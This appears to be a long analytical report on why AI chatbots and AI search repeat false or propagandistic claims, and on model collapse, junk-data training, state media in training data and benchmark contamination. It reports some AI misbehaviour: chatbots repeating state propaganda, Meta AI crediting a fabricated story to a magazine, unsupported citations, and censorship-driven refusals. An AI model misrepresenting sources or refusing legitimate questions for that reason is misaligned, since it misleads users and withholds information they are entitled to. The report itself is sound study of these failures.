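| October 2024 | 25 | 22 | 31 |
| November 2024 | 27 | 18 | 32 |
| December 2024 | 40 | 22 | 51 |
| March 2025 | 31 | 11 | 35 |
| April 2025 | 28 | 13 | 33 |
| June 2025 | 28 | 12 | 32 |
| July 2025 | 20 | 5 | 21 |
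| August 2025 | 35 | 0 | 35 |

From August to August, the rate of false claims nearly doubled. From July to July, it fell by a third, and the false share of answered prompts halved. The highest figure comes from December 2024, well before the supposed peak. (The January and May 2025 editions had different designs. One covered seven languages, and the other tested only claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites.)

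The web can't have become nearly twice as polluted with false claims between July and August 2025. NewsGuard says the July figure was low because there was less breaking news that month. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) similarly attributes the June figure to wars and shootings that month, when reliable reports often came later than false ones. Six of eleven chatbots repeated a claim that flight-tracking data showed China sending cargo planes with military aid to Iran. Britain's *Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au had also carried the story, so even a retriever limited to established news outlets could have fetched it.

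The results for individual chatbots differ. The Decoder notes that Perplexity debunked every claim it was given in August 2024 and repeated almost half of those it was given a year later. Perplexity had refused nothing in 2024 and already searched the web, so neither fewer refusals nor the addition of search can explain the rise, but new claims, a worse web or changes to its own system could. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that Claude's rate of false answers didn't change and that Gemini's rose from 7% to 17%. Each chatbot got only 30 prompts, so Gemini went from two false answers to five. The differences between chatbots are still informative, because they were all given the same claims in the same month, when the web was roughly the same for each. In August 2025 the rate ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi.

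The figure has since fallen to just over 28% in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), which tested eleven chatbots, with DeepSeek added, on ten new claims. It fell while the AI-written share of the web was still growing, so neither this fall nor the 2025 rise is proof of a change in the quality of the web. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) covers the same eleven chatbots but gives no overall rate.

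### The same chatbots in English and Mandarin

A better comparison keeps the date, the claims and the chatbots the same and changes what the chatbots are likely to read. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, came close to this in a NewsGuard audit of eleven chatbots. They tested ten false pro-China claims, five about Taiwan and five about the West, in English and Mandarin. The chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin, excluding prompts written from a propagandist's perspective. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to the two languages' sources, since Chinese state media heavily influence what is available in Mandarin.

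This is a small natural experiment, a comparison in which circumstances rather than a researcher change the factor of interest. Each language has 220 answers, so the gap amounts to about 20 false answers. Even if all the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 4.3 points, and a 9-point gap would only just be distinguishable from chance. But each claim accounts for 22 answers per language, and chatbots that find the same pages tend to make the same mistake, so one or two claims that were much better covered in English could have produced the whole gap.

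ChatGPT, Gemini and Pi did worse in English than in Mandarin, while the other eight chatbots did worse in Mandarin. If language made no difference, there would still be about an 11% chance of at least eight of the eleven doing worse in Mandarin. Meta AI had the widest relative gap, giving false answers 10% of the time in English (two answers) and 25% in Mandarin (five answers).

The breakdown by subject doesn't fit the explanation very well either.

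| False claims repeated (%) | English | Mandarin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about the West | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| Claims about Taiwan | 33 | 38 | 5 |

Lin and Blachez suggest that state media dominate the coverage of Taiwan in particular, because other countries report little of its local news. One might then expect the language gap to be widest there, and it is narrower. Perhaps good reports on these claims were scarce in English too. In English, moving from the West to Taiwan raised the rate by 18 points, twice the effect that the audit found for language. (The two Mandarin figures average 31.5%, slightly below the published 33%.)

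Changing the language of a question also changes more than the search results. A model may be less capable in Mandarin, or its makers may have done less safety training in it. It may also have learned from more state media text in Mandarin, and so could repeat a claim without reading any documents. Some evidence does suggest that the documents chatbots retrieve are a cause. Asked in Mandarin whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot said yes and cited the state news agency Xinhua. Asked in English, it found no credible evidence for the petition. Chatbots cited the Chinese sites of Russia's Sputnik nine times in Mandarin answers and never cited Sputnik in English ones.

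Other examples can be explained at least as well by the model's weights as by the information it retrieved. When Lin and Blachez asked Pi in English to write a post about a false claim, it refused. When they asked in Mandarin, it ignored the request and replied that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China, a statement it could produce without searching. Stock phrases like that appeared in 18% of Mandarin responses and 7% of English ones.

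An auditor could separate these explanations by translating the pages fetched for the English question into Mandarin and supplying them with the Mandarin question. If the chatbot then debunked the claim, the cause would be the pages originally fetched for the Mandarin question, and if it still repeated the claim, the cause would be the model.

The evidence for Hindi is more direct. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions written from the same day's BBC reports in six regional services. Accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the services and 79.3% for Hindi. The researchers had AI models sort all 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material, and in 32.7% it had answered from a related source with different facts. When a chatbot found a correct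 source, it nearly always answered correctly, so the chatbots' Hindi wasn't the main problem.

That result suggests that much of the fault lies with the search, not with the state of the Hindi web. The BBC's Hindi article existed, but the chatbots often retrieved an English page instead. Some of them may not have had access to the article. The BBC tells AI crawlers not to access its site, and Claude never cited it, whereas Grok cited it in 28.5% of answers. Some of the fault also lies with the grading. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. BBC Hindi gave 7%, an English industry site gave 10–12%, and the chatbot that answered 10% got no credit, although it had represented its source fairly.

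### When the difference is mostly refusals

A month after the July audit compared languages, Lin and Blachez compared chatbots by country of origin in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (2026). Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, so it doesn't by itself show that they had read more propaganda.

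This kind of refusal comes from how the company trained or configured its system, under pressure from the censors, and not from the pages the search returns, so cleaning up the web would not remove it. Refusals made the Chinese chatbots look worse in this audit's headline figure because NewsGuard counted every failure to debunk. In the August 2025 audit it counted only false claims, so the refusals of 2024 made the earlier chatbots look better.

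### Chatbots against ordinary search results

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes an audit that, unlike these, shows what a person would have found without a chatbot. In July 2026, NewsGuard and the American public broadcaster NPR took 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the narrative was true. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, and collected the AI summaries that three of the engines show above their results.

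NPR asked three things about each AI answer:

1. Did it begin with an accurate yes or no, or challenge the false premise directly?
2. Did it accurately analyse the premise or the sources at any point?
3. Did it reach the right conclusion?

An answer with three yeses counted as a debunk, one with three noes as a complete failure, and one with a mixture as "muddled". The chatbots debunked about three quarters of the narratives. For the comparison with search engines, NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the narrative at all, and a page of search results only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically.

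By these rules, the chatbots failed less often than the search results, and the AI summaries failed more often. A search engine passed if its first page had at least one good link. This lenient rule makes the chatbots' lead more impressive, but it also makes the comparison rough, because a page with nine false links and one true one would have passed even though many readers would have clicked on a false one.

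The search results give a rough sample of what the web offered on each question, a little like the human readers who showed how well GPT-5 could have done. AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines listed them, so avoiding such sites doesn't explain why the chatbots did better. They probably did better because of how they weighed what they read. Claude is a partial exception, because state-aligned sources turned up more often in its failures than in its successes. Those sources may have misled it, or those questions may have had few other sources.

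Google's AI summaries debunked most of the narratives, Bing's failed on most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bevendorff and colleagues had found DuckDuckGo's links almost identical to Bing's in 2022 and 2023. If that still holds, much of the difference between Bing's and DuckDuckGo's summaries must come from the software that writes the summaries or decides when to show one. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so the engines' scores cover different sets of questions.

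Google argued that many of the "failed" responses offered useful context and links, and that questions like these are rare in normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar complaint. NPR's example from Meta AI shows why some responses are hard to score. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI presented the story as a report in the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, then added in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count answers of this sort as debunks. If such questions are rare, the test shows less about everyday use, but the products can still be compared because they all got the same questions.

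The questions that NPR reported as failures no longer produce an AI summary on Bing, and Google has updated some of its responses. An auditor who repeated the test now would see an improvement even if nothing else had changed.

NPR concluded that the chatbots did surprisingly well, while NewsGuard's headlines were alarming, but their results were similar. The chatbots debunked about 75% of false claims in NPR's test and 75% in NewsGuard's July 2025 edition. In the English half of the July 2026 audit, they repeated false claims 24% of the time. The tests differ in their claims and scoring, but they give no sign of a steady decline.

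### Few reliable pages, or many false ones

NPR also reports on a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich. Wack found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are sparse. This would explain much of the variation in NewsGuard's figures. A news story may have five false pages and no reliable ones in its first days, then ten reliable ones a fortnight later. The chatbots would do better by then, even with the same five false pages still online. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, and says that repeating a test later will probably give different results because debunks have appeared since. Its figures therefore depend partly on how quickly journalists and fact-checkers work.

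A scarcity of reliable pages is also confounded with gaps in the model's training. Subjects with few reliable pages now probably had few when the model was trained, so the model has learned less about them and, as the *ClashEval* tests suggest, is more likely to repeat a false page's claims.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit, tests whether chatbots repeat Russian disinformation because they have been deliberately manipulated or because reliable information is scarce. In March 2025 NewsGuard had reported that chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network in 33% of answers, and suggested that Russia was flooding the web to influence AI models. On 22 April the researchers ran 13 prompts on four chatbots, four times each from two countries, which gave 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. All 34 answers that cited one came from narrowly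 worded prompts about details that mainstream media had hardly covered. The three prompts on widely debunked claims produced no Pravda citations.

The researchers conclude that these were data voids, which is also how Google explained its advice to eat rocks. Their evidence is suggestive, but a propagandist can create a data void by inventing a story so specific that nobody else has written about it, so finding one doesn't rule out manipulation. The study does clearly show how much the results depend on the method. Two audits of Pravda's claims, about a month apart, produced figures of 33% and 5%. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. NewsGuard defends its leading and malicious prompts as realistic. The results were also noisy, with Gemini's verdict on the same prompt differing between runs 17% of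 the time.

If the problem is a scarcity of good pages, publishing one should help. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* reports that four leading models correctly rejected 93% of fabrications that a certified fact-checker had debunked and 76% of the others. The overall figure of 81% implies that only 18 or 19 of the 63 fabrications had a fact-check. Fact-checkers also tend to choose prominent stories, which attract other coverage, so the fact-checks may not account for the whole 17-point difference. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, ran a more direct test by asking several chatbots before and after a fact-check was published, and got misinformation both times. A correction helps a search-connected system only if the retriever finds it and the model relies on it.

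### Scoring accuracy and support separately

Auditors can learn more about the cause of an error by checking whether the cited page supports the answer than by checking only whether the answer is true. If the answer repeats a false claim from the page, the page was bad, but the page can't be the source of the error if it never made the claim.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports the largest audit of this kind, which produced the figure of one unsupported claim in nine. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, the researchers ran 55,393 trending searches, 7,583 of which produced an AI Overview. An AI model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages. It found that the cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and contradicted one another on 1.4%. People who checked 100 of the model's verdicts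 agreed with 98.

The cited sites averaged 0.732 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.611 for the ordinary links on the same page, though the first link tended to score higher than the cited sites. Xu and colleagues also found that the quality of the sources was largely independent of how faithful the claims were to them. Better pages would therefore do little to reduce unsupported claims, which arise mainly when the system writes its answer from the pages.

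The 11% is probably too high, because Xu and colleagues couldn't read social media and video pages, which may have contained some of the missing claims. If those pages supported every contradicted or missing claim in the overviews that cited them, the total would drop to about 5.3%. On climate searches, only 48% of claims had support, because most were weather forecasts. Google had probably reported the temperature correctly, but the page had changed by the time the researchers saved it, hours or days later. To avoid mistaking a faithful answer for a fabrication, an auditor has to save the page at the moment of the answer.

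*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of medical AI Overviews, handles missing pages more carefully. It scores accuracy (against criteria set by physicians), source quality and support separately. If a cited page was unavailable and the others didn't back a statement, the researchers classed the statement as indeterminate instead of unsupported. They could score only 12,175 of 24,060 statements, partly because Google had attached no citation to some of the rest. One clear failure was an overview answering a parent who asked whether to call a doctor about a child's bumped head. It said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

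AI search can become more accurate while its cited sources support fewer of its correct answers. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Is Eating Itself & The SEO Industry Is The Source* describes an analysis of 4,326 tests with short factual questions, which the AI company Oumi did for *The New York Times*. AI Overviews answered 85% correctly when they ran on Gemini 2 and 91% on Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that the cited sources didn't support rose from 37% to 56%.

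| AI Overviews (%) | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85 | 91 |
| Correct and supported | 54 | 40 |

The answers improved, but the share that readers could verify fell steeply. The newer model may draw more of its answers from training and add citations afterwards. Oumi also makes HallOumi, the program that checked support in the medical audit, where it was more likely than human coders to call a statement unsupported. If Oumi used it here, both support figures may be too low, though that alone wouldn't explain why support fell. The web and Google's choice of sources may also have changed between the two tests. Google could isolate the model's effect by running Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 on the same saved pages, but outsiders can't choose which model writes an AI Overview.

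## How polluted training data changes the model itself

An assistant can repeat an error from a web page without searching the web, because its model may have learned from that page in training. Suppose a content farm publishes a wrong sales figure in spring, an AI company collects the page for training in summer, and the resulting model reaches customers in autumn. The new model may then give the wrong figure even with search switched off, because an error that began on the web has become part of the model.

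### Learning from copies of copies

Model collapse can occur when successive models each learn from text that earlier models wrote. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish two stages. In early collapse, a model loses the rare material in its data. In late collapse, its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

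The simplest case involves no language at all. Draw $n$ numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those numbers most probable. Then draw $n$ numbers from the fitted curve, fit again, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. Numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is too small on average, by a factor of $1-1/n$. After $t$ rounds the expected variance is

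$$\mathbb E[\sigma_t^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t}\sigma_0^2$$

With $n=100$, an average of about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds. A few runs with a large variance pull this average up, so most runs end with less, and half end with less than about 13%.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects the estimate and keeps the expected variance constant, but it doesn't prevent collapse. In a typical run, only about 36% of the variance is left after 100 rounds, and Shumailov and colleagues prove that with this estimator the variance still goes to zero if the process continues long enough.

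Rare items disappear in a similar way. If one document in 1,000 is about an obscure subject, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of containing none. A model that copies the sample exactly will then never write about the subject, so no later model can learn about it from that model's output.

Sampling is the only source of error in these examples, but Shumailov and colleagues name two more. The model may be unable to represent the data, as when a single bell curve has to fit data with two peaks, and the training procedure may be imperfect.

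### The experiment that named the problem

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a very small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, and had the model predict the next 64 tokens after each block. They then trained the next model on those continuations, and so on for nine generations.

The first model learned from real Wikipedia articles and had a perplexity of 34 on real Wikipedia text, which means it was about as uncertain of the next token as if it had to choose among 34 equally likely ones. When later generations learned only from generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original articles, perplexity rose only slightly. By the ninth generation without real text, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list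 of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The set-up was harsher than the web in several ways. Each generation's text entirely replaced the previous generation's, and nobody filtered it. The researchers also generated the text with beam search, which keeps only highly probable continuations, so some variety would have been lost even if each model had learned its data perfectly. They checked whether repeated phrases were the cause, but penalising repetition made things worse, roughly doubling the perplexity. The experiment shows that collapse can happen in a language model, but it can't be used to predict how fast it would happen on the web.

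### Keeping the real data

The most important of these assumptions is that new text replaces old. Suppose researchers want to estimate the average height of a population in which heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm. They measure 100 people, generate 100 artificial heights around the estimated average, and make a new estimate from those alone. To keep the algebra short, assume they know the standard deviation and use it throughout.

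If each artificial batch replaces the last, every round adds a fresh error of the same typical size. If the researchers keep all the batches, including the real one, batch $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives, so its error counts for only $1/i$. The variance of the estimate after $t$ rounds is

$$\text{replace: }\ \frac{t\,\sigma^2}{n}\qquad\qquad \text{keep: }\ \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{1}{i^2}<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

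| Data after 100 rounds | Typical error (cm) |
|---|---|
| The latest artificial batch only | 10 |
| One real batch and 99 artificial ones | 1.3 |
| The one real batch alone | 1.0 |
| 100 real batches | 0.1 |

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports the same pattern for linear regression, the fitting of straight-line relations. The error keeps growing when synthetic data replace real data, but soon levels off when synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data. In experiments with several kinds of generative neural network, keeping the original data avoided collapse, according to the review of earlier work in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024).

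Synthetic data can make a model worse without causing it to collapse. In the table, adding 99 artificial batches to the one real batch makes the estimate slightly worse, while adding 99 more real batches would have made it ten times better. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise notes that accumulating too much synthetic data gives a worse final model than training on real data alone.

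*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training as a random walk, where each round moves the model's parameters a random step. Larger samples make the steps smaller. In the height example, doubling the batch size every round would keep the typical error below about 1.4 cm, even if each batch replaced the last. A biased estimation method speeds up collapse, which is why the maximum-likelihood curve lost variance faster than the corrected one.

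The web is closer to the accumulating case, because old human-written pages mostly stay online or in saved crawls, and AI writes only part of what is new. This is reassuring for well-covered subjects, but less so for a recent event or a small company, where no older human text exists and most pages may be AI rewrites of one or two originals.

### Filtering and checking

AI companies can filter the data they collect or generate before training on it. Many of the results from 2025 and 2026 concern a verifier, which is anything that accepts or rejects synthetic examples at this stage. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset of synthetic data worked much better than unverified data, and in some settings better than the full human-written dataset.

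This is possible because the verifier adds information that the model lacked. A program that runs code against tests can pick out the correct solutions from a model that is usually wrong, and the next model can learn from those. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) works out when such filtering improves a linear regression model. Filtering removes some of the random error but can add the verifier's bias, so the outcome depends on that bias, how strict the verifier is and the number of synthetic examples. In the height example, a verifier that used an average 2 cm too high, and rejected heights far from that value, would pull each estimate upwards.

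Good verifiers are easy to build for mathematics and code, but checking a company's quarterly sales requires the company's filing or something equally reliable. People also filter AI text when they decide what to publish, but a content farm selects for clicks, which may not make the text more accurate.

### Training on junk

Low-quality text can damage a model without any chain of generations, and people can write it as well as machines. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, gave four small models extra training on posts from Twitter, now X. They defined junk in two ways:

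- **Engagement.** Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement at all.
- **Quality.** GPT-4o-mini sorted posts into high-quality ones and junk, such as clickbait and conspiracy theories. It agreed with human annotators 76% of the time.

Each model was trained on the same amount of text, regardless of the share of junk, and then trained in the same way to follow instructions. The table shows Llama 3 8B's results on school science questions, answered with step-by-step reasoning, and on a test of finding and combining information in long texts.

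| Score | Before | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, engagement junk | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Science, low-quality junk | 77.2 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 67.7 |
| Long texts, engagement junk | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Long texts, low-quality junk | 93.9 | 93.8 | 93.4 | 93.0 | 92.9 | 86.2 |

Scores fell fairly steadily as the share of engagement junk in the training data rose. Low-quality junk did hardly any harm until every post was junk. Most reasoning errors occurred because the models skipped steps. More instruction training and further training on clean text repaired only some of the damage.

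On one test of how readily the model goes along with harmful requests, training on only low-quality posts raised its risk score from 61.4 to 84.4. The score also rose to 83.8 in the control, which was trained on only high-quality posts, so almost all of the increase came from the extra training itself. Training on engagement junk did have a clear effect on the same test, with a score of 88.8 against 68.0 for its control.

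The engagement comparison also has a weakness, because the junk posts were much shorter than the control posts. Training on very short texts might well teach a model to skip steps and lose track of long documents, whatever the texts say. Xing and colleagues found that popularity and shortness contributed to different kinds of decline, so length isn't the whole explanation.

The experiment also differed from how companies train new models. It put about 1.2 million tokens of tweets at the end of training, where text can have an outsized effect. A company training a new model filters out much of the junk first and mixes the rest into trillions of tokens of other text. At 20% junk, the scores in the table were within a point of the control.

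### State media in the weights

Training text can also change what a model says about a subject without making the model less capable. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) combines six studies to examine whether governments influence AI models through the news media they control.

The researchers first searched CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, for Chinese documents that shared distinctive five-word sequences with material scripted or curated by the Chinese state. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese ones, which is roughly 41 times the rate at which documents matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

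AI companies don't publish the training data for their commercial models, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the models' output. They gave the models the first half of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media. The models completed 3–10% of these phrases correctly, at least as often as they did for phrases from ordinary web text.

These two studies show that the text was available and that models had probably been trained on it. To test whether such training changes a model, the researchers trained Llama-2-13b, whose weights are public, further on state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, against about 50% if the training had no effect. Answers in other languages also shifted, most of all in languages with a similar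 writing system. As with the tweets, this material was concentrated at the end of training, so the result is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a commercial model.

Two audits then compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine annotators, who didn't know which language an answer had come from, judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. The last study covered 37 countries where one language is dominant. Models tended to favour a government more in its country's language than in English where the press was less free, but there was little difference where the press was very free.

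The cross-country result is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. The Llama experiment makes training data a plausible explanation, because the researchers controlled what the model was trained on. The experiment also makes it more likely that part of the gap NewsGuard found between Mandarin and English answers comes from the weights.

Asking one model in two languages is a better test than comparing Chinese models with Western ones, because it at least removes the differences between companies. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points out that the two groups of models may differ because of government regulation or training data, and that the Chinese state also influences the data.

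### Separating training effects from retrieval effects

Model collapse changes a model's weights, so it can't explain why an assistant gets worse while its weights stay the same. Papers on "retrieval collapse" and "RAG collapse" describe changes in what a model reads, which can happen without any training.

If a model repeats a false claim that first appeared after its training data ended, the claim can't have come from its weights. An older claim could have come from either the weights or a search.

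Switching off search helps to tell whether the model learned a wrong figure in training or read it in a search result. If the new model gives the content farm's exact wrong figure with no documents, and the old model doesn't, the new one probably learned it in training. The match has to be exact because a model that doesn't know the figure may guess a wrong one. If the model answers correctly when given the company's filing, good retrieval can make up for the damage.

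None of this shows whether a general decline between two versions came from a more polluted web. A new version usually differs in its design, filters and later training as well as its data. To isolate the effect of the data, a company would have to use the same training recipe and filters on text from different dates.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data helped more than newer recipes. Using the 2025 data instead of the 2019 data cut the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of about 12, while newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Adding the separate effects of recipe and data explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the interaction between them,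 which complicates many other comparisons, was fairly small here.

The result is evidence against the idea that training data had been getting worse overall, but it doesn't show that the web was getting better. The 2019 collection held only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collections drew on much larger crawls and used trained filters to choose pages that improve a model. Better filtering could easily have outweighed a decline in the quality of web pages. Patel and Han also did not test synthetic data, and they suspect large models are less sensitive to data quality than the small ones they trained.

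A May 2025 opinion piece in *The Register* shows how easily people confuse the two routes. Steven J. Vaughan-Nichols complained in the piece, excerpted in Slashdot's *Some Signs of AI Model Collapse Begin To Reveal Themselves*, that AI search had been getting worse for a few months. When he searched for business figures, the results often came from bad sources instead of 10-Ks, the annual reports that US companies file with the SEC. He called this a sign of model collapse.

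His complaint is almost the same as the analyst's, and it is mainly about which pages a search product retrieved. He added that asking specifically for 10-K results worked, so the reports were available and the model could use them once the request directed the search to them. A change in ranking, more spam or vaguer search queries would each explain what he saw.

A new model trained on worse text might also write worse search queries, so the symptom doesn't strictly rule out a training effect. To support his diagnosis, he would have needed to show that successive models did worse on the same questions with search off, or when given the same pages, and that their training data caused the decline.

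### What the newest models show

The largest AI companies' models have kept getting better at predicting text, which is the task they are trained on in pre-training. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the log-perplexity, or loss, of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*), so a lower figure means better prediction. The figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since fallen below 0.8.

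Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. All 13 models were tested on the same text, taken from OpenAI's own code and kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time.

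If AI-written text were ruining training data in general, loss should have risen, or at least stopped falling. Loss should also reveal early model collapse, at least in code, because it rises sharply when a token occurs that the model gave almost no probability.

Loss nearly stopped falling for a while. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then solved the problem. Somebody who saw the figures in 2025 might have blamed a polluted web, but the later drop in loss fits gw's explanation better, since the web had not become any cleaner.

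The measurements have some weaknesses. The test set is small, and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens after GPT-4, which may affect the comparison if nobody corrected for it. The loss could also have fallen despite some harm from polluted text, because more computing power, better methods and better filters may have outweighed that harm. Cleaner data might have lowered the loss further.

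Code is also an odd way to test for damage from web data, but Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some reassurance. It measured 19 models with public weights on code, web text and other writing, all newer than the models' training data. Models that predicted one kind of text well generally predicted the others well too.

But an average over many tokens can't reveal a few false facts. Suppose pollution lowers a model's probability for the correct sales figure from 90% to 1%. That would ruin the answer and raise the loss on that token by 4.5. But it would add only 0.0000045 to the average over a test of a million tokens, far too little to notice beside a fall of 0.156 a year.

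Loss also doesn't measure how varied a finished assistant's answers are. OpenAI took its measurements on base models, before the training that turns them into assistants, and Kaplan notes that loss doesn't depend on that stage. A model can therefore score well on loss even if the assistant built from it recommends the same three restaurants to everyone.

A model can also keep a slant from its training text. The political science site Good Authority published a newer version of the state-media audit, which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with questions about politics in 38 countries. The less open a country's media, the more the answers in its language favoured those in power.

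## When the benchmark changes rather than the system

OpenAI's loss figures are informative partly because the company kept the test text out of its training data. Most public benchmarks lack this protection. Anyone can copy their questions and answers, and a model can then be trained on a copy or find one by searching during the test. Either way, its score rises without the model getting better at anything else.

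In an invented example, 30% of a test's questions have leaked. A model answers 95% of the leaked questions correctly and 60% of the others, so its score is

$$0.30\times 95+0.70\times 60=70.5$$

If the testers switch to new questions of the same difficulty, the score drops to 60%, even though the model hasn't changed. Leaks raise a score by the share of questions that leaked times the difference in accuracy between leaked and unleaked questions. Here that is 0.30 × 35, or 10.5 points.

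Leaks can also hide a real decline. Suppose the next model gets only 55% of clean questions right, but half the test had leaked by the time its makers trained it. The model scores 75%, which looks like an improvement of 4.5 points.

### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. A model writes a fix for each bug, and hidden automated tests check whether it works. The original fixes are public, and AI companies train on public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to find out what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the task for some bugs.

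Memorized training data was especially useful because many of the hidden tests were unfair. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an older model, o3, often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that was not in the task description. Another task's tests required the parameter "edit_only", which GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning as an addition from a later version of the software. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers would be unlikely to score much above 84%.

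OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and less serious leaks. OpenAI did not estimate how many points the leaks had added to scores on the old benchmark, so nobody can convert those scores into scores on the new one.

Test makers can get such an estimate by writing one pool of questions, splitting it at random, and publishing only half. The model in the invented example would score 70.5% on the public half and 60% on the private half. With 500 questions in each half, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so the comparison would reveal the 10.5-point gap but could easily miss a leak worth 2 points. The unpublished questions are also hard to keep private. Testing a commercial model means sending them to its provider, and an agent that searches the web passes parts of them to a search company.

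### Questions from before and after the cutoff

Testers without private questions often compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training cutoff, which is the date of the latest text in its training data. Questions published after the cutoff can't have been in that data, so if the model does worse on them, testers commonly conclude that it had memorised some of the earlier ones.

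*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) found that whether models do worse on material from after their training cutoffs depends heavily on how the questions are written. The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini write 1,643 multi-step questions based on mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025, and gave them to eight models from four companies. On average, the models did 2.19 percentage points better on questions from after their cutoffs. But when the researchers blanked out important terms in the abstracts of 400 of the papers and asked three of the models to fill them in, accuracy fell after the cutoff.

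| Change in accuracy after the cutoff (points) | Questions written by o4-mini (physics) | Fill-in-the-blank |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +3.7 | −0.7 |
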